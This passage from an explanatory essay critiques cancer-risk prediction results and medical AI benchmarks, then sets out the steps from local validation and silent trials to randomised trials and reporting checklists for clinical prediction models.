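The model has little or no advantage over the age and smoking rules for breast, colorectal and lung cancer, partly because a rule that flags 64% of people can't have a lift above 1/0.64, or 1.56. Its advantage over mutations is much larger. For stomach cancer, family history did better than the model, but the model's interval runs from 0.81 to 8.05, so which is better is uncertain.

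In their abstract, Park and colleagues describe the enrichment as three to six times higher than with traditional risk factors. That is true of nine of their 27 comparisons, and in five of those nine the risk factor is a family history of any cancer, which is a very weak predictor. (Their figures also differ in one place: for pancreatic cancer with 2% of people flagged, the model's lift is 10.2 in the table of results and 8.54 in the discussion. It is about twice the lift of family history or more in either case.)

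Several features of the design probably favour the model. The team used the same controls for every cancer, so the prostate test includes women. Doctors would apply the age rule only to men, which would halve the share flagged to 15% and double the rule's lift to 3.7 if half of the group are women. The model's lift was 4.1 with 20% of people flagged, so it would still be ahead, but by less than in the table.

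The breast cancer model also relied heavily on codes for a removed breast and for carcinoma in situ, an early growth that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue, so some of the "future" cases may already have had the disease or been treated for it. The prediction time was 12 months before the diagnosis for cases but 24 months before the last recorded condition for controls, which raises the case-control problem discussed earlier. On the other hand, the team left out age, sex, drugs and procedures, and adding them improved predictions for all eight cancers.

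The lifts in the table don't come from a foundation model. Park and colleagues tested two foundation models, but only by AUROC. For predicting pancreatic cancer three years ahead, boosted trees with the larger set of inputs had an AUROC of 0.732. CEHR-GPT had 0.796 with the same types of data, and MOTOR had 0.845 with laboratory results and other observations added. These gains are encouraging, but nobody has converted them into numbers of cancers found and false alarms.

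Among the 100,000 people with 100 future cases, flagging 1,000 people with a lift of 15.3 would find 15 cancers. Choosing people by inherited mutations would find about five. Finding three times as many is a real improvement, but the PPV is still only 1.5%, and 985 people would have a scan or other test without having the cancer.

Finding a cancer earlier doesn't always help either. Park and colleagues cite a five-year survival of 44% for early pancreatic cancer and 3% for late. Earlier diagnosis can produce part of such a gap even if treatment changes nothing, because a person diagnosed two years sooner lives two years longer after the diagnosis. The team warns about overdiagnosis, the finding of slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

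### Can a benchmark justify using a model?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a different team from Apollo's, argue in *Position* that benchmarks can't establish whether a model is ready to deploy. In their view, developers should use benchmarks to find candidate models, which then need other evidence, such as prospective studies, before anyone deploys them. They point out that many models at the top of benchmarks have done badly on seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. In one version of the abstract, they write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" deployment readiness, and in another they make the weaker claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little about" it.

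Their main subject is language models, which developers often test on medical exam questions that are unlike most of what happens in a clinic. Part of the argument is weaker for prognosis, because a prognosis task can match the intended use exactly, with the same kind of patient, prediction time and outcome. A hospital that calculates the calibration and PPV from its own recent records has a reasonable estimate of how the model would perform on its first day of use.

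The rest of the argument applies in full, because records of past care don't show how doctors would respond to the predictions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) illustrates this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. To find out why such a model did or didn't help, a hospital would have to compare doctors alone, the model alone and the two together, rather than just recompute the AUROC. It would also need the times of alerts and of doctors' actions to check whether staff ignored the alerts or had grown tired of them.

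A model may also rely on tests that doctors order only once they suspect a disease, as in the earlier diabetes example. It would then give little warning about patients whose illness nobody has noticed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking before deployment that the information behind a good score will be available when the model is most needed.

Developers of large suites can reasonably reply that they meant the suite as a quick first screen, not as a justification for deployment. The later steps require far more work. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people flagged for pancreatic cancer, 12 die of it with usual care and nine with early scans. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 18,000 people in each group. If the model flags 1% of people, researchers would have to score 3.6 million to find the 36,000 participants.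 They can't do this for hundreds of tasks, so they have to choose a few.

People who build AI systems, interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024), found benchmarks useful as a first indication of whether a new model is better than an old one. One had never seen anyone base a decision about launching a product on a benchmark, and another was nervous about people who do.

On a single task, a model with a clearly higher AUROC will usually also have a higher net benefit, once both models are calibrated. But AUROC is a poor way to choose among tasks, as the comparison of 0.93 with 0.71 showed. Developers could make the benchmark a better screen by specifying, for each task, what a doctor would do with a positive result and how many false alarms would be acceptable.

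### From a suite to a clinic

The first step after the screen is local validation: a hospital tests the model on its own recent patients, corrects the calibration and checks performance in the groups it serves. *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, by Bedi, Fries and Shah, adds a check for shortcuts in models that generate possible futures, such as Curiosity. Such a model might base its forecasts on administrative entries like discharge codes rather than on the patient's condition. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, by Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), is about language models, but it also calls for local tests that match the intended use and for the people affected to take part in the evaluation.

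The next step is a silent trial, which *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines as running the system inside the hospital's real software without affecting anyone's care. The hospital can then check whether the data arrive in time. For example, a diagnosis code that staff enter three days after a visit is present in a retrospective test but missing when the model has to make its prediction. The hospital can also choose a cut-off that produces a manageable number of alerts. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this step has received less attention than building models or testing them formally in clinics.

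A silent trial can't show whether the predictions change care, because nobody acts on them. The last step is therefore to let some doctors use the model, first on a small scale and then in a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) is a recent example of the small-scale stage. It evaluates SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, in an emergency department. SHAKED is not a prognosis model, so the study isn't evidence about Apollo or ReClaim.

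Guidance exists for reporting each of these stages:

- TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. It covers calibration, clinical utility and results for important subgroups.
- PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge such studies. It has separate questions about how a team developed a model and how it tested it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.
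- DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, such as the one of SHAKED.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

The first two are much easier to apply to a study of one model and one outcome than to a suite of 1,208 tasks. A team with a large suite could describe the shared template once and publish a table with a row for each task. Each row would give the number of events, the calibration slope and intercept, the PPV and net benefit at a stated threshold, and the same figures by age and sex. A hospital interested in heart failure could then judge the results for that task without relying on the mean of all the others.
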